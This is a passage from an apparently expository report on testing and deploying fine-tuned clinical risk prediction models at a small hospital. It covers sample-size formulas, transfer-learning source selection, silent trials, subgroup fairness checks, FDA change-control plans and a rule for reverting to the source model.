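Without the inner round in step 2, the hospital would choose the best of several models on the same patients it uses to score them, and the chosen model's score would be too high. Suppose someone fine-tunes 20 versions that all have a true AUROC of 0.75 and tests them on the 300 patients. With the standard error and correlation used above, the best of the 20 will score about 0.037 too high on average. With only four versions, the best will score about 0.020 too high, which is as large as the biggest gain at any of the NHS trusts. The unmodified model's score is not inflated in this way, so comparing the two would favour fine-tuning.

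The repetition in step 5 averages out the luck of the grouping and the seeds, but a hundred repetitions still contain only 12 deaths.

Cross-validation also has a small bias in the other direction. It tests models trained on 96 patients, whereas the hospital would install one trained on all 120. In the linear example, the target-only model's error would be 0.208 instead of 0.167, and the halfway model's would be 0.077 instead of 0.067. The source model's error stays at 0.100, so cross-validation makes it look slightly better by comparison. The usual intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the five training sets overlap and so their results aren't independent.

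The five fine-tuned copies may put their risks on slightly different scales, so pooling all 120 predictions before ranking them can lower the AUROC even if each copy ranks its own group well. Calculating the AUROC within each group avoids this, but the result is very noisy with only two or three deaths per group. The Brier score has neither problem, so it is a better main measure for a sample this small.

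### How many patients a test needs

For many years, the usual advice was to test a risk model on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005), in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, arrived at those numbers by simulation, using a model that predicts whether the tissue left after treatment for testicular cancer is benign. They needed 111 events for an 80% chance of detecting that the predicted odds were 1.5 times too high, and between 81 and 106 to detect a fall in AUROC from 0.83 to 0.73.

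A fall of 0.10 is much larger than most effects of fine-tuning, so the rule was not meant for the differences that matter here. It is also too simple for its original purpose. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found that 100 or even 200 events can be too few, especially for measuring calibration. Precision depends on the number of events, the total number of patients and how widely the model's predicted log-odds vary between patients. This variation matters because a calibration slope is the slope of a line, which is hard to estimate when nearly all the points lie close together.

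Snell and colleagues replace the rule with a simulation. The researcher specifies how the predicted log-odds will probably be distributed among the new patients and how well calibrated the model is likely to be. A program then generates many artificial samples of a given size, calculates each performance measure and its interval, and increases the size until the intervals are narrow enough on average. For the model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, which Debray and colleagues had tested on three samples, the required sample size was 2,430 patients, 531 of them with a clot.

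Riley and colleagues derived formulas that give similar answers without simulation, but the formulas require a single assumed value for each performance measure, which is what the study is meant to estimate. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) replaces each assumed value with a range of plausible ones. A researcher can then choose a sample size that gives a 90% chance of a narrow enough interval, instead of planning for the average case. The paper illustrates the difference with a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate.

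| | AUROC (interval width 0.10) | Observed/expected events (0.22) | Calibration slope (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley's formulas | 359 | 425 | 1,056 |
| Bayesian, average width | 351 | 430 | 1,064 |
| Bayesian, 90% chance of meeting the target | 399 | 522 | 1,181 |

In that population, 43% of patients deteriorated, and an outcome that common reduces the number of patients needed. When only 10% have the outcome, the same formula for the ratio of observed to expected events requires about 2,860 patients instead of 425. With the small hospital's 120 patients and 12 deaths, the interval for that ratio would run from 0.58 to 1.71 even if the model predicted exactly the right number of deaths.

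These formulas use approximations. For the earlier example with 300 patients, Riley's formula for the AUROC gives a standard error of 0.039 instead of 0.044, which would lower the smallest clear difference from 0.055 to 0.049. The formulas also apply to the performance of only one model. A hospital that wants to compare two models could adapt Snell and colleagues' simulation by scoring both on each artificial sample.

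### Uncertainty from training and uncertainty from testing

The intervals so far are for a fixed fine-tuned model and show how well it would do on more patients. They don't account for how much the model depends on which 120 patients the hospital had for training. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) shows how to separate these two sources of uncertainty.

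Their method draws thousands of sets of coefficients that are all compatible with the training data, and scores each set on the same test patients. The variance of those scores, $\sigma_M^2$, comes from training. The ordinary sampling variance, averaged over the draws, is $\sigma_V^2$ and comes from testing. The share that comes from training is

$$M^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_V^2}$$

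One study used the GUSTO-I heart-attack data to train a model on 1,231 patients (99 deaths) from one region and test it on 1,717 patients (95 deaths) from another.

| Measure | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Interval including training uncertainty | $M^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
| AUROC | 0.780 | 0.732 to 0.828 | 0.718 to 0.842 | 36% |
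| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |

Training uncertainty hardly affects the Brier score but doubles the width of the interval for the calibration slope. Adding test patients would therefore do little to settle whether this way of building a model gives well-calibrated risks, while adding training patients would help much more.

A hospital deciding whether to install the fine-tuned model it already has should use the usual interval, because that model will not change. A hospital that plans to fine-tune again every year, or a researcher asking whether fine-tuning on 120 cases is a good idea in general, needs the wider interval. Many published comparisons of fine-tuning methods, including the one from Ho Chi Minh City, reflect only the uncertainty from testing.

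For logistic regression, the plausible sets of coefficients come from the model's own standard errors. Neural networks have no convenient equivalent, but Sadatsafavi and colleagues also allow refitting the model on bootstrap samples of the training data. For a fine-tuned network, each refit should also use a new seed. With 12 deaths in the training data instead of 99, training would probably account for a much larger share of the uncertainty than it does in the table.

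### A test that rejects harmful sources

Some methods make the comparison part of training. *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Tian and Feng, 2021) presents Trans-GLM, a method for researchers who have several source datasets and don't know which ones will help. It tests each source on the target cases before using it. Trans-GLM works with linear, logistic and similar regressions and uses the lasso, a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

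The method first divides the target cases into three parts. It fits one lasso model to two of the parts and another to those two parts plus all the cases from source $k$, then scores both on the third part. After each part has had its turn as the test set, the average losses are $\hat L_0$ without the source and $\hat L_k$ with it. The method keeps the source if

$$\hat L_k - \hat L_0 \le C_0 \max(\hat\sigma,\ 0.01)$$

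where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the target-only loss over the three parts and $C_0$ is a constant. Finally, it fits a model to the target cases and all the remaining sources together, and uses the target cases alone to correct that model's coefficients.

This rule rejects a source only if the loss rises by more than the tolerance on the right-hand side, so a source can pass without improving the predictions. In the authors' software, glmtrans, the default value of $C_0$ is 2, according to R Documentation's *Transferable source detection for GLM transfer learning algorithm*.

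For the small hospital, that tolerance would be very loose. Each third of its data would contain 40 patients and about four deaths, so the loss would vary by about 0.10 from one third to the next and the tolerance would be about 0.2. Predicting a 10% risk for every patient gives a loss of 0.325. A source that raised every prediction to 37%, nearly four times the true risk, could still pass.

The method does much better when the samples are larger and the harmful sources differ more from the target. Tian and Feng prove that it identifies the useful sources with high probability once both the samples and these differences are large enough. In simulations with 200 target cases and ten sources of 200 cases each, it did almost as well as a version given the list of useful sources in advance. Using all ten sources did worse than using none when most of them were harmful.

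The test guards only against negative transfer, because its baseline is a model trained only on target data. It doesn't include the unmodified source model, so a source can pass even if the adapted model is worse than the hospital's original model.

### Estimating dementia in small groups

*Improving accuracy in the estimation of probable dementia* (Kim, Glymour and colleagues, 2025) applies glmtrans to a problem where some groups have very few cases. A large American survey of older people includes only brief memory tests, from which researchers estimate who has dementia. The best-known formulas for this are based on data from 856 people and work less well for Black and Hispanic participants. A random subset of the survey's respondents later had an hour-long assessment that gives a much better diagnosis.

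The source data covered 6,630 respondents whose diagnosis was estimated with the Hurd model, one of the existing formulas. The target data covered 2,388 people who had the detailed assessment. The two datasets therefore describe nearly the same population and differ mainly in how they define the outcome. Kim and colleagues fitted separate models for each racial and ethnic group among people who answered for themselves. In the target data, only 23 of the 315 Black participants and 18 of the 190 Hispanic participants had dementia. The built-in test did not detect negative transfer.

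| Group and model | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, unmodified Hurd model | 0.064 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Black, refitted to target data | 0.061 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Black, transfer | 0.049 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Hispanic, unmodified Hurd model | 0.075 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic, refitted to target data | 0.056 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Hispanic, transfer | 0.052 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| White, unmodified Hurd model | 0.060 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
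| White, refitted to target data | 0.057 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| White, transfer | 0.056 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The study comes unusually close to the four-way comparison, and its results match what theory predicts. Refitting on about 20 cases made predictions very overconfident, with calibration slopes of 0.29 and 0.08. Refitting was therefore harmful by that measure, even though the Brier score improved. Borrowing from the source avoided most of the overconfidence. Among White participants, with 155 cases, borrowing made almost no difference.

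The comparison did not include a recalibrated Hurd model. The unmodified model's calibration intercept was −1.23 for Black participants and −1.15 for Hispanic participants, compared with −0.15 for White participants. The model seems to have overestimated the risk of dementia in the two smaller groups, and a new intercept alone might have produced much of the gain.

The scores also favour the newly trained models too much. Kim and colleagues trained each model on a bootstrap sample of the target participants and then tested it on all of them, so on average 63% of the people tested had also been in the training sample. The unmodified Hurd model didn't have this advantage. The refitted model did and still scored worse than transfer, so that comparison is more convincing. But the Hurd model is an ordinary probit regression without a lasso penalty, so the penalty may explain part of the difference.

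With 23 cases, an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.8, the improvement of 0.03 among Black participants would be less than one standard error of the difference. The standard deviations that Kim and colleagues report are smaller because they reflect only changes in the training sample, not the test sample.

### Deciding when the test is inconclusive

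Most tests on a few hundred patients will leave it unclear which model is better, but the hospital still has to use one of them. Waiting for a significant result means using the source model in the meantime. The hospital can instead use whichever model has the higher expected net benefit now and calculate separately, with a value-of-information analysis, whether more data is worth collecting.

Net benefit depends on the risk threshold $z$ at which doctors would act:

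$$\text{NB} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{z}{1-z}\cdot\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}$$

The factor $z/(1-z)$ is the weighting from the ovarian tumour example, and it equals one ninth at a threshold of 10%. A gain of 0.001 is equivalent to correctly flagging one more patient per 1,000 with no additional false alarms.

More data have value only if they might change the decision. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, estimate that value by simulation. They use the existing patients to generate many possible populations consistent with the data. For each population, they simulate a further study, add its results to the existing data and choose the option that then looks best. The expected gain from the study is the average true net benefit of those choices minus that of the option that looks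 best today.

They applied this to a heart-attack model tested on 500 patients, 43 of whom died, and compared using the model with treating everyone and treating no one. At a 2% threshold, testing the model on another 1,000 patients would gain 0.00101 per decision, compared with 0.00125 for unlimited data. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, more data would gain nothing, because the first 500 patients left almost no doubt that using the model was best.

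The total gain also depends on how many decisions the model will inform. Across the 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, a gain of 0.00101 means about 800 more correctly flagged patients. At a hospital with 2,000 relevant patients a year, it means two more. Looking up the outcomes of 1,000 patients takes the same effort in both cases.

Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024) extend the method to data that would also improve the model in *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*. They note that the extension applies when a hospital updates a model for a new population. It can handle more than one candidate model, so it can compare the source model and the fine-tuned model directly.

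In the earlier example of the hospital with 300 test patients, suppose the threshold is 10%, the two models put one patient in ten on different sides of it, and the fine-tuned model's net benefit is higher by 0.004. The standard error of that difference would be about 0.007, so the result is far from statistically significant. If the hospital had no prior reason to favour either model, there would be a 28% chance that the fine-tuned model is really the worse one, so it would still be the better choice.

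Testing both models on another 300 patients would then gain about 0.0006 per decision. For a hospital with 2,000 patients a year, that is worth roughly one more correctly flagged patient each year. Collecting the outcomes is probably worthwhile if they are already in the hospital's records, but it may not be if someone has to telephone every patient.

The hospital may well have reason to favour the source model, because fine-tuning on few cases often does harm. Suppose that before the test it expected fine-tuning to lower the net benefit by 0.002, give or take 0.005. Combining that expectation with the test result would make the two models' expected net benefits almost equal. The additional 300 patients would then be worth more, about 0.0008 per decision, and the hospital could keep the source model in the meantime with no expected loss.

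## What is checked between adaptation and clinical use?

Testing a fine-tuned model on past patients doesn't show how well it will work on live records, where laboratory results may come late or a field that was complete in the research data may be empty. Before anyone acts on the model's predictions, a hospital can run it on current patients and hide its predictions from staff. Researchers call this silent evaluation, a silent trial or shadow mode. The hospital should also run the unmodified source model on the same patients for comparison.

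### A silent trial that exposed a file-format problem

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a network that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys have an obstruction that needs surgery. On held-back images from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. They then ran it for five months on 523 kidneys from 150 new patients in Toronto, without showing clinicians the predictions. The AUROC was 0.50, and the network flagged every kidney as obstructed.

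The new patients were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. But giving the network each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84 with no new training data. Fine-tuning on the PNG files might also have raised the AUROC, but the hospital would then have attributed the improvement to the training and missed the formatting problem.

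A fault this large shows up quickly. If a model flags every one of the first few dozen patients, people can see the problem without knowing the outcomes. Smaller drops in performance take much longer to detect. If the small hospital had 2,000 relevant patients and 200 deaths a year, a full year of silent running could provide enough data to distinguish a fall in AUROC of about 0.025 from chance variation.

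Kwong and colleagues next added the 523 kidneys to the training data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the retrained network reached 0.92, up from 0.84. The two figures come from different patients, and 11% of kidneys were obstructed in the second trial, compared with 26% in the first. The researchers don't report how the earlier version performed on the second group, so it isn't clear from the trial whether retraining helped.

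### Running several models on the same live records

A hospital can compare models without installing all of them. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) trained separate networks at three German hospitals to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury (*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*). Software at each hospital stored the inputs to every live prediction. The researchers later ran the other two hospitals' networks on these inputs to simulate how those networks would have performed at that hospital.

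At discharge, the local networks had an average AUROC of 0.942 on live patients, almost the same as their 0.948 on past records. The networks from other hospitals averaged 0.863. In the worst case, a kidney-injury network lost 20.5 points.

For these results, Sun and colleagues compared unmodified source models with target-only models trained on more than a decade of local records, and did not test fine-tuning. They compared hospitals only at discharge, when a patient's record is nearly complete. A warning would be more useful at the end of the first day, but even the local networks averaged only 0.831 at that point.

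With the same kind of log, the small hospital could repeat its four-model comparison on live patients. It could also test next year's version on this year's patients, provided it hadn't trained that version on them.

Staff could see the local networks' alerts but not the outside networks' output, and this can bias a comparison. Suppose the small hospital already uses the source model, which gives a patient a 40% risk of dying. Staff start treatment early and the patient survives. A fine-tuned model whose predictions are hidden from staff gave the same patient a 5% risk, so it scores better, although the patient might have died without the source model's warning. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that such feedback can make a successful model appear to get worse. The fairest comparison therefore hides both models' predictions, but a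 hospital can hardly do that if its staff already rely on one of them.

Asking staff whether the alerts were right is a poor substitute for checking patient outcomes. At one of the German hospitals, users dismissed 37 kidney-injury alerts as false alarms. Twenty of those patients had already been discharged and had final diagnosis codes, and four of the 20 had kidney injury.

Evidence on silent evaluation in general is still scarce. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs or is overseen after development, and few of them involved silent evaluation. One of those few tested a model that guides the use of blood cultures, and the model performed steadily while clinicians could not see its output. El Arab and colleagues also cite a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and others, which found inconsistent terms and reporting and no formal guidance.

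*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends freezing the model before the silent run, then measuring its calibration, its performance in subgroups, its delays and how often inputs are missing. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), an NHS team used the results of a silent run to configure its software and prepare its safety documents.

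### When the average improves and a small group loses

A fine-tuned model can perform better overall but worse for a minority of patients. Suppose a tenth of the small hospital's patients belong to one ethnic group. About 12 of the 120 training cases come from that group, and perhaps one of those patients died. If fine-tuning improves the Brier score by 0.005 for everyone else and worsens it by 0.03 for this group, the overall score still improves by 0.0015.

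Salmani and Lewis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, looked for this kind of harm in a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, trained new final layers on 6,400 images from 200 people, and compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch.

| | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 91.7% |
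| Gap between best and worst age groups | 5.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Gap between men and women | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |

Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have chosen the pretrained network. But the reported p-value of 0.0009 makes the evidence that pretraining caused the age gap look stronger than it is, because it reflects variation between ten training runs on the same 200 people. The six age groups averaged about 33 people each, so a gap of five points could come from the images of two people. Most of the pretrained network's layers were also frozen, which may have contributed to the gap.

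Salmani and Lewis also describe earlier experiments by Salman and others, who planted biases in source models. The biases often survived fine-tuning, even when the target data didn't contain them, so fine-tuning on a balanced local sample doesn't guarantee a fair model.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) describes subgroup checks as a core requirement of ethics boards during the silent stage. Small subgroups limit what these checks can show. In their second silent trial, Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, based on only six obstructed kidneys. An exact calculation gives an interval from 54% to 100%. The interval would be wider if some of the kidneys belonged to the same child. For children with swelling on both sides, they report the same sensitivity and interval based on a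 single obstructed kidney.

The intervals were probably so narrow because of bootstrapping. Resampling six correct predictions always gives six correct predictions. Kwong and colleagues conclude that the model is safe for every subgroup, but these numbers can't support that conclusion.

To show with 95% confidence that a model flags at least 90% of the patients in a group who die, a hospital needs data on 29 deaths in that group, even if the model misses none of them. If the group makes up a tenth of patients and a tenth of the group dies, that takes about 2,900 patients, or nearly a year and a half at the small hospital.

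Without waiting for outcomes, the hospital can run the source and fine-tuned models silently and measure how much fine-tuning has changed the average predicted risk in each group. If the average has doubled in a group that contributed one death to the training sample, the hospital has almost no evidence for the change. It could keep using the source model until it has more cases, or pool its results for that group with those of other hospitals.

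### What guidance asks for

TRIPOD is a family of reporting standards for prediction models. Its version for data from several hospitals or studies, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023), advises researchers to measure a model's performance in the new data before updating it. This gives them the unmodified model's score to compare with.

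Researchers often don't report how a model performs after they update it. *Quality and transparency of reporting derivation and validation prognostic studies* reviewed models that predict a second stroke and found 23 external tests in which researchers also updated the model. Only 13 of the 23 reported results for the updated model, and only two reported trying a smaller update first.

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers and found wide agreement that an updated model needs a new evaluation. It also found a growing consensus on how to update regression models, but no methods for updating complex models such as deep networks.

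Later guidance has not filled the gap. *Developing clinical prediction models* (2024) notes that methods developed for regression can also be applied to machine learning. That is true of recalibration, which needs only a model's predictions, but the advice does not cover how many layers a hospital should train or when it should stop training. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed models already in clinical use and found that many seemed to have no updating strategy. It recommends deciding in advance when and how to update a model.

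### Regulation of local fine-tuning

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI products as devices. A manufacturer that plans to change its model after approval can submit a predetermined change control plan with its marketing application (current guidance in FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without new applications. Some other changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

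Under FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, a plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It gives a protocol for managing data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and releasing the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks. A company that wanted to fine-tune its model at each hospital would therefore have to specify in advance what it will retrain, what data it will use, and what test each local version must pass.

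That test is the difficult part because a small site has too few deaths to make it reliable. A plan could let such sites re-estimate only the intercept, or require a minimum number of deaths before any fine-tuning.

FDA's recommendations are not binding and address manufacturers. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own initiative can't assume that the manufacturer's plan covers the change. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. His proposal might not help the small hospital, which is not an academic centre.

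Regulators in other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for doing so (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

### A rule for going back

El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to a definite response. For a fine-tuned model, the simplest response is to return to the unmodified one. The hospital should write the rule before the silent run begins, because people who have spent months adapting a model may find reasons to excuse a bad result. The small hospital, with 2,000 patients a year and 10% mortality, might adopt this one:

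1. Keep the source model as the default. Switch to the fine-tuned model only if it has a better Brier score and at least as high a net benefit after a year of silent running, with no unexplained change in predicted risk for any group.
2. After the switch, keep the source model running silently.
3. Check each month what share of patients the fine-tuned model flags. If it flagged 20% in the silent run, return to the source model when the share falls below 10% or rises above 30%, unless the source model's share has changed in the same way.
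4. Compare deaths with predictions each quarter. If the fine-tuned model predicted 50 deaths among 500 patients and 64 or more occurred, return to the source model if its prediction was closer.
5. Start a new silent run before using any newly fine-tuned version.

Step 3 includes a condition about the source model because some faults affect both models. If the laboratory changes its units or a scanner changes its file format, going back to the source model won't help, and the hospital has to repair the data feed.

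Step 4 applies only when there are more deaths than predicted, because fewer may mean that staff are acting on the warnings and saving patients. For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't return to the source model just because it now has the better Brier score. Once staff can see the fine-tuned model's predictions, they can prevent deaths it predicted, which makes its score worse.

If the fine-tuned model is well calibrated, chance alone would produce a quarter with 64 or more deaths in at most about one year in ten. If the true odds of death were 1.5 times the predicted odds, about 70 patients would die in a quarter, and the count would reach 64 in roughly four quarters out of five. The hospital could choose a lower limit and accept more false alarms, since mistakenly returning to the original model would lose only the improvement from fine-tuning, which is often small.
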